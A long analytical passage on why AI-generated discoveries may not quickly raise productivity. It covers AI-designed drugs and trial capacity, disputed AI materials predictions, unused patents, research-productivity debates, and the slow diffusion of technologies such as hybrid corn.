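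The psoriasis drug zasocitinib worked very well in two Phase III trials, where 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, the first drug to act on the same target (Marian Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA has yet to decide whether to approve it (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Calling it an AI drug is questionable, though. Nimbus, the company that found it, used both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

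Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find new biology, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. But the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years. The larger trial, which began in September 2026, will test whether the improvement lasts.

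There have been failures as well. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same kind did little good. A better molecule would probably not have helped Exscientia.

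### Which failures better molecules can prevent

Most drugs that fail late in development fail because they don't work well enough. A study summarised in deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence* found that 54% of late-stage drugs failed. Of these failures, 57% were for lack of efficacy, 17% for safety and 22% for commercial or funding reasons.

If better design removed every safety failure, late-stage success would rise from 46% to about 55%. Removing every efficacy failure would raise it to 77%. Gains in Phase I help less than they seem to. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% of those pass Phase II, and 25 to 30% of those pass Phase III, so about 6% pass all three. If every drug passed Phase I and nothing else changed, that share would rise to about 9%.

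A better molecule can prevent some efficacy failures. A drug may fail because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue or because side effects keep the dose too low, and chemists can often fix both problems. When AstraZeneca reviewed its pipeline from 2005 to 2010, it found recurring weaknesses in the choice of target, the amount of drug reaching it and the choice of patients. Better molecules can get more of the drug to the target, but they cannot help if the target does not matter to the disease, if the body has another way to do the target's job, or if blocking the target is itself harmful.

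The protein KRAS is an exception because the biology was sound and only a suitable molecule was missing. Researchers knew for decades that KRAS drives many cancers, but it has no obvious pocket where a drug could bind. Chemists eventually found a hidden pocket, and drugs followed. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, which acts on KRAS and related proteins, for previously treated pancreatic cancer that has spread. For targets like this, whose role in disease is already known, better molecular design can lead to a treatment. The decisive advances on KRAS came from conventional chemistry and structural biology, as Stańczak and Niazi point out, and AI models that invent molecules have yet to produce a clinical KRAS drug. Tumours also evolve resistance to these drugs, so one good molecule is often not enough.

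The same distinction helps to explain AlphaFold's limited effect on drug development so far. A protein's predicted shape can help chemists find a place for a drug to bind, but they cannot learn from it whether blocking the protein would help anyone. Hill and Stein found that early drug developers have not moved towards the newly covered proteins, as one would expect if not knowing a protein's shape was rarely the obstacle. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a protein and a drug fit together, also has technical limits. Stańczak and Niazi cite an independent test of such models on structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy depended strongly on how similar a structure was to the training examples, so the predictions are least reliable for the unfamiliar chemistry where drug designers need them most.

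### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

In materials science, AI has widened the gap between predictions and tests much further. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, a slower physics calculation checks the promising ones, and the results are used to train the network further. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known crystals, and about 381,000 of them still looked stable when compared with one another.

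"Stable" here means that, according to a calculation at absolute zero, the crystal would not release energy by breaking down into other known compounds. A stable crystal may still be impossible to make at a workable temperature, or have no use. When the paper appeared, other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, about 1 in 500. This is good evidence that the predictions are often right, but those researchers were not working from GNoME's predictions, so the figure doesn't measure how often a prediction leads someone to make the crystal. Neither the paper nor the critiques that followed identify a GNoME crystal in commercial use.

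In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined Google DeepMind's list of crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements so scarce that nobody would build a product from them. The chemists still thought the method was promising and expected the list to contain some striking compounds. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all of its own paper's claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the crystals. That answers doubts about whether the crystals can exist, but the chemists had mainly questioned whether they were new and useful.

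The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make compounds predicted by calculations from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) rechecked the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had found no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose metal atoms are mixed at random rather than arranged in the predicted regular order. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

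The dispute matters because the robots had apparently replaced one bottleneck with another. They mixed and heated powders quickly, but identifying the products still required an expert. If the software misidentifies a product, the laboratory reports a false success and everyone who relies on it wastes their time, as they would with a drug that passed a flawed trial.

### Proofs that a computer can check

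Checking whether a result is true is far easier in mathematics. If somebody writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from the previous ones. Writing such proofs used to be slow. Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, and referees spent years on it before reporting that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to produce a computer-checked version, which took until 2014. AI can now do much of this writing, which has cut the time for some very long proofs to weeks. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the program checks only the proof, and the theorem may not say what its author meant.

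These checks do not establish that a result is useful, and an algorithm from November 2026 shows how far a correct result can be from a useful one. Given a set of places and the cost of linking each pair, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a program could always find one without random choices in linear time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that does. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). People rather than a proof checker tested the algorithm, and this took them less time than the problem had been open.

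The improvement will probably be tiny for anyone who lays cables or groups data. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan published a minimum spanning tree algorithm that uses random choices and takes linear time on average. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published one that needs no random choices and misses linear time only by a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Two years later, Pettie and Ramachandran described an algorithm that is provably as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, although nobody knew how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing edge weights, as the classic form of the problem requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm already runs in linear time. We would then have learned something important about an algorithm we already had, without making it any faster.

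Testing whether an algorithm is useful is also cheap. A programmer can write it, run it on real networks and compare running times within days or weeks. In medicine, by contrast, testing whether a discovery is useful costs far more than all the work before it.

### Where a flood of discoveries would get stuck

Low success rates do not by themselves create a capacity limit. Austin (2021), in *Opportunities and challenges in translational science*, says that turning a laboratory idea into a treatment takes more than 20 steps and over 20 years, and that fewer than 1% of ideas succeed. Austin argues for improving the weakest steps rather than adding more "shots on goal". This is good advice about cost, but the sign of a capacity limit is a success rate that falls as the number of ideas rises.

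In medicine it probably has fallen. Austin notes that scientists understood the molecular basis of almost 7,000 diseases by 2021, up from fewer than 20 forty years earlier, yet fewer than 600 diseases had any approved treatment. The comparison is loose, because many of the newly understood diseases are very rare and understanding a disease is only a start. Trials offer more direct evidence. Roland reports that drug development in 2025 took as long as at any time in the past decade, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients. Rentosertib's Phase III trial treats each patient for one year, but the main results will come about three years after the first dose, presumably because finding patients will take most of the other two years. GB-0895's developers expect enrolment in their trials to take more than two years.

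Patients can join only a limited number of trials. If AI designed ten asthma antibodies as promising as GB-0895, testing them all in the same way would take about 15,700 people with severe asthma. Money would also run short. Companies brought 79 new active substances to patients worldwide in 2025, and Austin puts the cost of developing a drug at over $2 billion, including failures. At that rate, developing ten times as many would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. The cost would fall if fewer drugs failed, and AI may also help to recruit patients and run trials. For now, though, medicine has limited capacity to test drugs, in addition to the delay that comes from the diseases themselves.

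With the number of trials fixed, the surest way to get more treatments is to raise the share of trials that succeed. Doubling the Phase II success rate would double the number of drugs entering Phase III without requiring more Phase II patients. A larger pool of candidates could help raise that rate, provided that developers learn to pick better targets, but trial results so far don't clearly show that AI has helped them do this.

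Testing capacity also limits materials science, but much less severely. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 381,000 stable crystals, and 300 laboratories would need a year. Laboratories would not need to try them all. GNoME's developers picked out 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions and so be useful in better batteries, and one A-Lab could attempt those in about five months. Measuring how well each one conducts and checking the robots' work would take longer, but laboratories can hire people and buy equipment for both. Engineers would then have to charge and discharge a battery for months or years to see how it ages, and more money would do little to shorten that delay.

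Mathematics and algorithms come closest to having no limit on how many discoveries can be tested. Checking a formal proof by software takes little computing, the total grows only in proportion to the number of proofs, and the software is as accurate on the thousandth proof as on the first. People will still have to read the theorems to find out which ones matter.

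## Turning a working idea into a product that sells

A battery material that has passed years of charging tests still needs a company to notice it, pay for its development and persuade customers to buy it.

### Why firms do research in order to borrow

Companies get many of their innovations from outside. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a company's ability to do this depends mostly on what its employees already know. An engineer who has never worked with batteries may not see why a paper on a new electrolyte matters, and could do little with it even if they did. Cohen and Levinthal draw on psychology, including an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who were new to programming.

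A company's research produces inventions and also gives the company a staff who can understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal cite several studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of outside information. A company that closed its laboratory because AI had made discoveries nearly free would lose this ability along with the laboratory's own inventions. It might also struggle to regain that ability, because learning builds on earlier learning.

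US companies have already moved some way in this direction. According to the National Science Foundation, basic and applied research made up about 30% of corporate R&D in 1985 and less than 20% in 2015. The rest was development. People also learn from development work, so the effect on absorptive capacity is uncertain.

One remedy is to give somebody the job of following outside research and explaining it to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal call such people gatekeepers and see two problems with relying on a few of them. The colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. And when a field is changing fast, nobody can be sure which part of the company could use a given finding, so it is better for many employees to watch for new ideas. Those employees should have varied training, because a team that shares one specialised language communicates well internally but may ignore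 outside ideas, a habit known as "not invented here".

Limited absorptive capacity (the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge) can both delay a company's use of discoveries and limit how many it uses. The company may need years to build expertise in a new field, and even then its specialists can assess only so many discoveries a year. The limit on the whole economy is much looser because many companies can learn at once.

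More technical knowledge does not always bring larger gains. In *Translating AI into scientific impact*, Tan, Chen and Bu (2026) studied papers outside computer science that cited AI research. These papers generally received more citations than others, and the proportional gain was largest at institutions with middling AI expertise. Tan, Chen and Bu suggest that researchers there know enough AI to use it well but stay closer to other fields' problems. The sample included only institutions with a sustained record in AI research, so "middling" does not mean weak. Citations are also only weak evidence of whether a product will sell.

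### Patents that nobody uses

Patents give a rough idea of how many inventions companies leave unused. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) surveyed US inventors whose patents had also been filed in Europe and Japan, usually a sign that the owner expected them to be valuable. Four to seven years after the application, companies had not used 45% of the patents in a product, a process, a licence or a start-up.

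| Reason for not using the patent | Share of unused patents |
|---|---|
| Still exploring the commercial possibilities | 48% |
| Blocking other firms | 35% |
| Technology or market changed | 30% |
| Stopping rivals from inventing around another patent | 24% |
| Company shrank that line of business | 21% |
| Serves as a research tool | 18% |
| No technology yet for applying the invention | 13% |
| Complementary technology delayed | 10% |
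| No interest from possible licensees | 9% |
| New line of business failed | 8% |
| Low technical level | 7% |
| No capital to start a new firm | 6% |

Few inventors blamed a lack of capital, but the survey asked only about capital for starting a firm. An inventor at a large company may not know why managers chose to fund something else. The answer "still exploring" is also ambiguous, because some of those patents were probably moving slowly towards a product, while others may have been waiting for engineers who never became available.

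Owners can also benefit from leaving a patent unused, because it still blocks competitors. In the 1940s du Pont patented over 200 substitutes for nylon to protect the original. AI that can design substitutes by the thousand would make this much cheaper. In the survey, 17% of all patents were unused at least partly to block competitors, but only 3% were unused for that reason alone.

Other surveys give similar totals. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) surveyed inventors in Europe, Israel, the US and Japan about applications to the European Patent Office. Companies were using 62% of the granted patents and 50% of the inventions whose applications had been rejected or withdrawn, so use depends surprisingly little on getting the patent. Earlier surveys cited in the paper found that 36% of patents in Europe and 38% in the US and Japan were unused.

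Universities commercially exploit a smaller share of their inventions than companies do. For European universities and public research organisations, the share is about a third, according to the European Patent Office. Many of their other inventions are not yet advanced enough to sell, so the gap does not show that universities are bad at finding buyers. An AI company that discovers an enzyme is in much the same position as a university, with an early-stage result and usually no factory, sales force or customers in that industry.

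These surveys took place within about eight years of the patent application, so they can't show that a patent will never be used. Their definitions and samples also differ too much to show whether the unused share rises when there are more patents, which would suggest limited capacity. Not every unused patent is a loss. US owners eventually abandon most patents, and Gruner found that later patents cite the ones owners keep more than twice as often as the ones they abandon. An abandoned patent may have been used, but the difference in citations suggests that owners tend to keep the better inventions.

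### How many similar products a market can pay for

A company may leave a good invention unused because it would not earn back its development cost. Suppose that treatments for some disease bring in $3 billion of profit before development costs, that each new drug costs $1 billion to develop, and that equally good drugs share the market equally. Three companies with one drug each would break even. If a fourth joined them, it would earn $750 million before development costs and so lose $250 million. If AI found ten such drugs, companies would have reason to develop only three, even if investors and trial sites were plentiful.

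This capacity limit comes from customers' spending. It wastes discoveries but does little harm, because patients gain little from a fourth drug that is no better than the first three (though more competition may lower prices). A clearly better drug would take more than an equal share of the market, so somebody would have reason to fund its development. A treatment for a disease that has none would create a new market. If development cost $300 million instead of $1 billion, the same market could support all ten drugs.

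### Informing buyers and taking rivals' customers

Customers may not buy a better product because they haven't heard of it or don't believe the seller's claims. This is why seed companies sent salesmen to promote hybrid corn to farmers. Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how much selling matters, because prescription records show what doctors chose.

In 2017 Ian Larkin and colleagues published a study of 19 US teaching hospitals that had restricted visits from drug-company salespeople. They compared the hospitals' doctors with similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions, promoted drugs lost 1.67 percentage points of market share from an average of 19.3%, a fall of about 9%. Drugs without such promotion gained 0.84 points. The hospitals chose their own policies, so other changes at the same time may explain part of the difference.

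Because these are market shares, they show doctors switching between drugs, but not whether salespeople also help get treatment to patients who would otherwise have gone without, which matters more for health. Suppose a campaign wins 100 patients for a new drug. If 50 of them had no treatment before and 50 were taking a rival drug that works 90% as well, the benefit is the same as treating 55 untreated patients. If all 100 were taking the rival drug, the company's sales are the same, but the benefit is equal to treating only 10 untreated patients.

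Some trials come closer to measuring the effect of information alone. In these trials, a pharmacist or doctor with nothing to sell visits prescribers to explain the evidence on a treatment. A 2007 Cochrane review by Mary Ann O'Brien and colleagues found that such visits typically moved prescribing about 5 percentage points towards the recommended practice, so publishing the evidence had evidently not been enough. But the effect is modest, and many of the visits aimed to reduce the use of unsuitable drugs, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly prescribers would adopt a new drug after learning about it.

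Sales visits take up doctors' time, which would not grow in proportion if ten times as many new drugs reached the market. Companies would compete for the same attention, and the more similar their drugs were, the less benefit patients would get from whichever company won.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Each researcher now adds less to economic growth than before, and economists disagree about why. Part of the reason may be that turning ideas into products has become harder.

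In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones and two co-authors argued that ideas are getting harder to find. They treated productivity growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. Karthik Tadepalli's 2025 essay in *Asterisk* summarises the evidence. The density of transistors on computer chips has grown by about 35% a year for decades, but keeping this up took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

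Tadepalli objects that this method counts everything that happens after an invention as part of research. If breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate, and the formula would show a decline in the breeders' productivity. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that farmers have stopped buying good seeds.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps by counting patents. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. They also counted "breakthroughs" (patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones) and citations from other firms' patents.

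Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level by 2012–16. They fell among publicly listed companies, which helps explain why earlier studies found a decline. Those studies mostly covered manufacturers, whose share of patents dropped from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

Fort and colleagues then looked at how a firm's patenting changed with its research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By 2012–16, it obtained about 4.6% more. Returns still diminish as a firm spends more, but less sharply than before.

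Fort and colleagues also tested whether firms now produce fewer patents than their research spending would predict. They found a clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test. One of these is the most obvious version, which compares all granted patents with R&D spending, and they accept that it gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to find. But the decline may be partly an artefact of the test, which allows the effect of spending to grow over time. When that effect grows, the part of patenting that spending doesn't explain tends to shrink.

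### Two meanings of "harder"

The two findings conflict less than the titles of the papers suggest. Fort and colleagues set out a standard formula for the number of new ideas per year:

Ȧ = δHA^(1−β)

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *H* is the amount of research, δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder it becomes to keep the stock growing at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate the *growth rate* of ideas per researcher, which is δA^(−β). Fort and colleagues measure the *number* of new ideas per unit of research, which is δA^(1−β).

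If β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, each researcher finds twice as many ideas as before but adds only half as much to the growth rate. Steady growth would therefore need more and more researchers as the stock of ideas grows. So a rise in patents per dollar does not refute Bloom and colleagues' main point, that sustaining exponential growth takes ever more research.

Research spending by US firms rose 2.9-fold over about 35 years. If productivity grew by a steady 2% a year, its yearly gain in absolute terms doubled over that period. The productivity gain per research dollar therefore fell by about 30%, while patents per dollar rose by 50%. By this rough arithmetic, the gain per patent fell by more than half. Either the average patent is worth less than it used to be, or the economy has become worse at using patents.

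### How good a measure patents are

Companies keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these inventions may matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. Companies may also take out more patents for the same amount of invention. Applications to the US patent office rose by 39% between 2005 and 2012, and the surveys of inventors show that some patents exist partly to block rivals.

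The measures of quality help, but they also have problems. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply in the middle of the period, with personal computers and the internet, then fell back to a level still above where they started. Later patents in a new field share its new vocabulary, so the method may credit a fast-growing field with more breakthroughs than its usefulness justifies.

Patents predict growth, which is a better check of their value. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. If firms were filing more and more worthless patents, the link would probably have weakened.

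But this check works in percentages, so it can't show that each patent is worth as much as before. A firm with 10 patents needs one more to increase its stock by 10%, while a firm with 100 needs ten. The link could stay as strong while each additional patent contributed less. The link is also only a correlation, since a well-run firm may patent more and sell more.

### What has fallen

Fort and colleagues divide the sales growth of patenting firms into a part that their patents predict, a part that changes in employment predict, and the rest.

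| Five years | Total growth (%) | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

(Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

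The contribution of patents has held up. They predict 8 points of growth in the first twenty years and 11 in the second. Growth unrelated to patents has fallen, but only compared with the late 1980s and 1990s. It was lowest in 1977–82. Part of its peak in 1987–92 is an artefact, because the sales census began to cover finance and property companies in 1992, and the 2007–12 period includes the financial crisis. The figures in the table look more like a rise followed by a fall than the long-term decline for which the 2025 version of the paper reported "strong evidence".

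### Have markets stopped rewarding innovators?

Tadepalli concludes that markets are at fault, because firms are as inventive as ever but the better ones no longer win customers from the worse ones. One piece of evidence is the 2025 version's finding that the average patent now adds less to its owner's stock-market value, though the 2026 version leaves this measure out of its main results. Another is a study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, which found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share.

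Fort and colleagues' results offer only mixed support for the idea that markets have stopped rewarding innovation. From 1987 to 2002, patenting firms grew faster than other firms. This advantage then disappeared, and by the 2010s they were growing more slowly. Yet among patenting firms, those that added patents faster still saw their sales per worker grow faster, and by a wider margin than before. The data also leave out sales by foreign branches, which matter more for innovative firms now that many of them manufacture abroad.

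The published estimates do not directly test Tadepalli's claim. They use sales per worker, or sales adjusted for changes in employment. A firm that wins customers usually hires people to serve them, so these measures can miss some of its growth. Fort and colleagues have also estimated the effect of patents on sales without this adjustment, but have not released the result. It would show more clearly whether inventive firms still expand as they used to.

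### The warning about AI

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, apply the findings to AI. They write that even if AI supplied the ideas of millions of geniuses, a productivity boom might not follow, because something other than a shortage of ideas has been holding growth back. The possible causes they list include ideas spreading more slowly between firms, the labour force growing more slowly, and large companies using political connections to protect themselves.

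The warning does not follow from the estimates, though it may be right. Fort and colleagues' equation adds growth from patents to growth from everything else, so a fall in one does not reduce the other. Taken at face value, the equation implies that extra ideas would raise firms' growth at least as much as they did in 1980, although growth would start from a lower base.

The warning would be justified if firms' gains came partly at one another's expense. Suppose a firm that out-invents its rival gains 5% in sales and the rival loses 5%. If both double their inventing, neither gains anything. A comparison of firms would still show the more inventive ones growing faster, and the cancelled gains would appear as a fall in the growth common to all firms. That would fit the estimates, and the example of ten similar drugs gives reason to expect it. But nobody has shown that it explains the slowdown,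 and Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may instead now benefit less from one another's ideas.

### Akcigit and Ates on firms that fall behind

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates give the most specific account of how that could have happened. They built a model in which leading firms compete with laggards, and used it to compare possible causes of the decline in competition, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. In the model, almost all of the decline came from laggards catching up with leaders more slowly. Goldschlag and Ozimek add that slower catch-up would also fit the rise in market concentration and profit margins and the fall in the number of new firms.

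Tadepalli treats this as more evidence that markets fail to reward the best firms, but in Akcigit and Ates's model the leaders are the more productive firms, and the problem is that others don't learn from them. Stronger competition is the remedy when customers stay with inferior companies, because it lets better products win sales. Companies that cannot learn from the leaders need better access to knowledge instead, through licences, staff who change jobs, or less restrictive patents.

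Slower catching up is also only a partial explanation, since laggards might fall behind for many reasons. Leaders may hold blocking patents or own data that nobody else can get, or the technology may have become harder to copy. The timing also fits poorly, because Akcigit and Ates say knowledge began to spread more slowly in about 1980, but the growth that patents do not explain kept rising until around 1990.

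Cohen and Levinthal's account also suggests that firms which fall behind will find each new advance harder to use than the last, because they have less of the knowledge they need to understand what the leaders are doing. Unless AI helped these firms learn too, abundant discoveries would then mostly benefit the companies that were already ahead.

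## How long new technologies take to spread

Even a product that sells well usually takes years to reach most of the people who could use it. A few buy it at first, then many do within a short period, and growth slows again once only the reluctant remain. A graph of the share of users over time is therefore S-shaped. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

Y = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

*Y* is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year *t*. *K* is the share who will ever adopt it (the ceiling), *t*₀ is the year in which half of those people have done so, and *k* is the speed of adoption.

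If everyone eventually adopts, the odds Y/(1 − Y) grow by a factor of e^k each year. Going from 10% to 90% of users raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes (ln 81)/k or 4.39/k years. With a k of 0.3, that is about 15 years. The technology first needs 8 years to get from 1% to 10%, and during that time it can easily look like a failure.

### Copying others or waiting until it pays

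One explanation for the S-shape is that people copy those they meet. If users and non-users mix at random, the share of people who adopt each year is kY(1 − Y), where Y is the share who already use the technology and k is a constant. This produces the logistic curve. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and slow at the end because few non-users are left. Economists call this an epidemic model because infections can spread in the same way.

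The other main explanation is that people adopt a technology once it becomes profitable for them. A large firm may profit from an expensive machine that would lose money for a small firm. As the machine gets cheaper or better, more firms can profit from it. If the benefits to different firms follow a bell curve and the price falls steadily, a few firms buy early, most buy in the middle and a few buy late, which also produces an S-shape. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describes both kinds of model, as well as models in which the benefit shrinks as competitors adopt and others in which firms hurry to adopt early.

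The two explanations predict such similar curves that the shape alone can't show which is right, but they call for different remedies. Free demonstrations would speed up copying but do little for a firm that would lose money on the machine, while a price cut would help that firm.

Both models describe how one technology spreads in isolation, so in both, a thousand discoveries could spread at once, each on its own curve, without slowing one another. If that is accurate, slow spread delays gains but does not waste discoveries.

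### Hybrid corn

The classic case is hybrid corn, which farmers grow from seed that breeders make by crossing inbred plants. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, gives the main dates:

| Year | Progress of hybrid corn in the US |
|---|---|
| 1917–18 | Donald Jones develops the modern method of crossing |
| 1925 | First commercial sale |
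| 1933 | 0.7% of Iowa's corn land, 0.1% of the nation's |
| 1936 | Iowa passes 10% |
| 1943 | 99.5% of Iowa's corn land |
| 1960 | 96.3% of the nation's corn land |

The Iowa figures for 1933 and 1943 imply a *k* of about 1.0, so farmers' adoption would have risen from 10% to 90% in little more than four years. Getting from Jones's method to the first 10% had taken about 18 years.

The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied how Iowa farmers decided whether to adopt hybrid corn seed. Gross interviewed about 300 farmers in two communities, Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In their 1943 paper, Ryan and Gross reported that farmers mostly first heard of the seed from salesmen, but that neighbours did more to persuade them to try it. In a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*,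 they noted that even in this rapid case, some farmers started using the seed ten or more years after others.

The economist Zvi Griliches studied why regions differed in their adoption of hybrid corn. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and in smaller farming districts, and compared the starting dates, speeds and ceilings. He summarised the results in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960).

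When an area began adopting hybrid corn depended mainly on when suitable seed became available. A hybrid bred for Iowa might do badly in Alabama because the growing season, insects and diseases are different, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area. Seed companies began where they expected the most profit. Parts of Iowa reached 10% adoption in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not get there until after 1948. Griliches warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay, because good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Adoption looks slow on a national graph partly because breeders had not yet developed seed for every area.

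How quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn depended on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more almost everywhere. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only 3 on land that produced 20. Farmers switched faster where yields were higher and where each farm grew more corn. The share of corn land eventually planted with hybrids followed a similar pattern. It reached nearly 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the seed often didn't pay for itself.

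Griliches thought that personality and education might explain which farmers adopted the new seed first, but that these differences mostly averaged out between regions. He admitted that their effects are hard to separate from the effect of profit, since poor land and poor people tended to be found together. Profit and copying are also hard to separate. Farmers doubted the new seed, and almost none planted all their land with it the first time. A large improvement is easier to notice on a trial plot or a neighbour's field, so a more profitable seed should also spread faster by copying.

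### Was the seed worth buying?

Sutch argues that hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage in 1936. Griliches's evidence for the 15 to 20% gain came from sources published between 1940 and 1952, none of which measured the advantage when the first farmers switched. Sutch credits the early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one of the hybrids coped well with dry weather.

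Hybrid corn yielded more than ordinary corn in official tests in Iowa. Sutch compares the two in 166 combinations of district and year, and hybrids were at least 1% ahead in all but two. But higher yields did not necessarily mean higher profits, because farmers had to buy new hybrid seed for each crop, whereas they could save ordinary seed from their own harvest. Hybrids also needed fertiliser and machinery to reach their highest yields.

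Sutch's objection is strongest for the years before 1937, when hybrids covered little of Iowa's corn land and almost none of the country's. It weakens Griliches's explanation of why some regions later switched faster than others less, because the seed was improving by then. The early years still matter because later farmers could copy the first adopters. If official promotion persuaded those first adopters, a discovery's profitability may not be enough to start its spread.

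Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with the logistic curve, because it treats time as the cause of adoption. He had also tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

### Two centuries of technologies

Three studies estimate how long whole countries take to start using new technologies:

- Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, cover 15 technologies in 166 countries and find an average lag of 45 years after invention.
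- Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, cover 25 technologies in 139 countries and find an average of 42 years.
- Fink and colleagues extend that work to 31 technologies, also in 139 countries, and find an average of 41 years.

The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the studies share much of their data and use similar methods.

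None of them observes the date when a country began using a technology. They infer it from how the growth in use slows down. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a technology is a series of improving versions, and each new version adds less the more versions a country already has. The growth from new versions is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year the country started using the technology. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the US adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. With those dates, the growth from new versions in 1913 would have been about eight times as fast in Japan as in the US.

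The method often produces impossible dates. In the 2008 version, Comin and Hobijn discarded nearly a third of the estimates because they implied that a country had started using a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. They had no similar test for dates that were much too late, so the average may be somewhat too high. A few very long lags also raise the average, which was 47 years in that version, compared with a median of 35.

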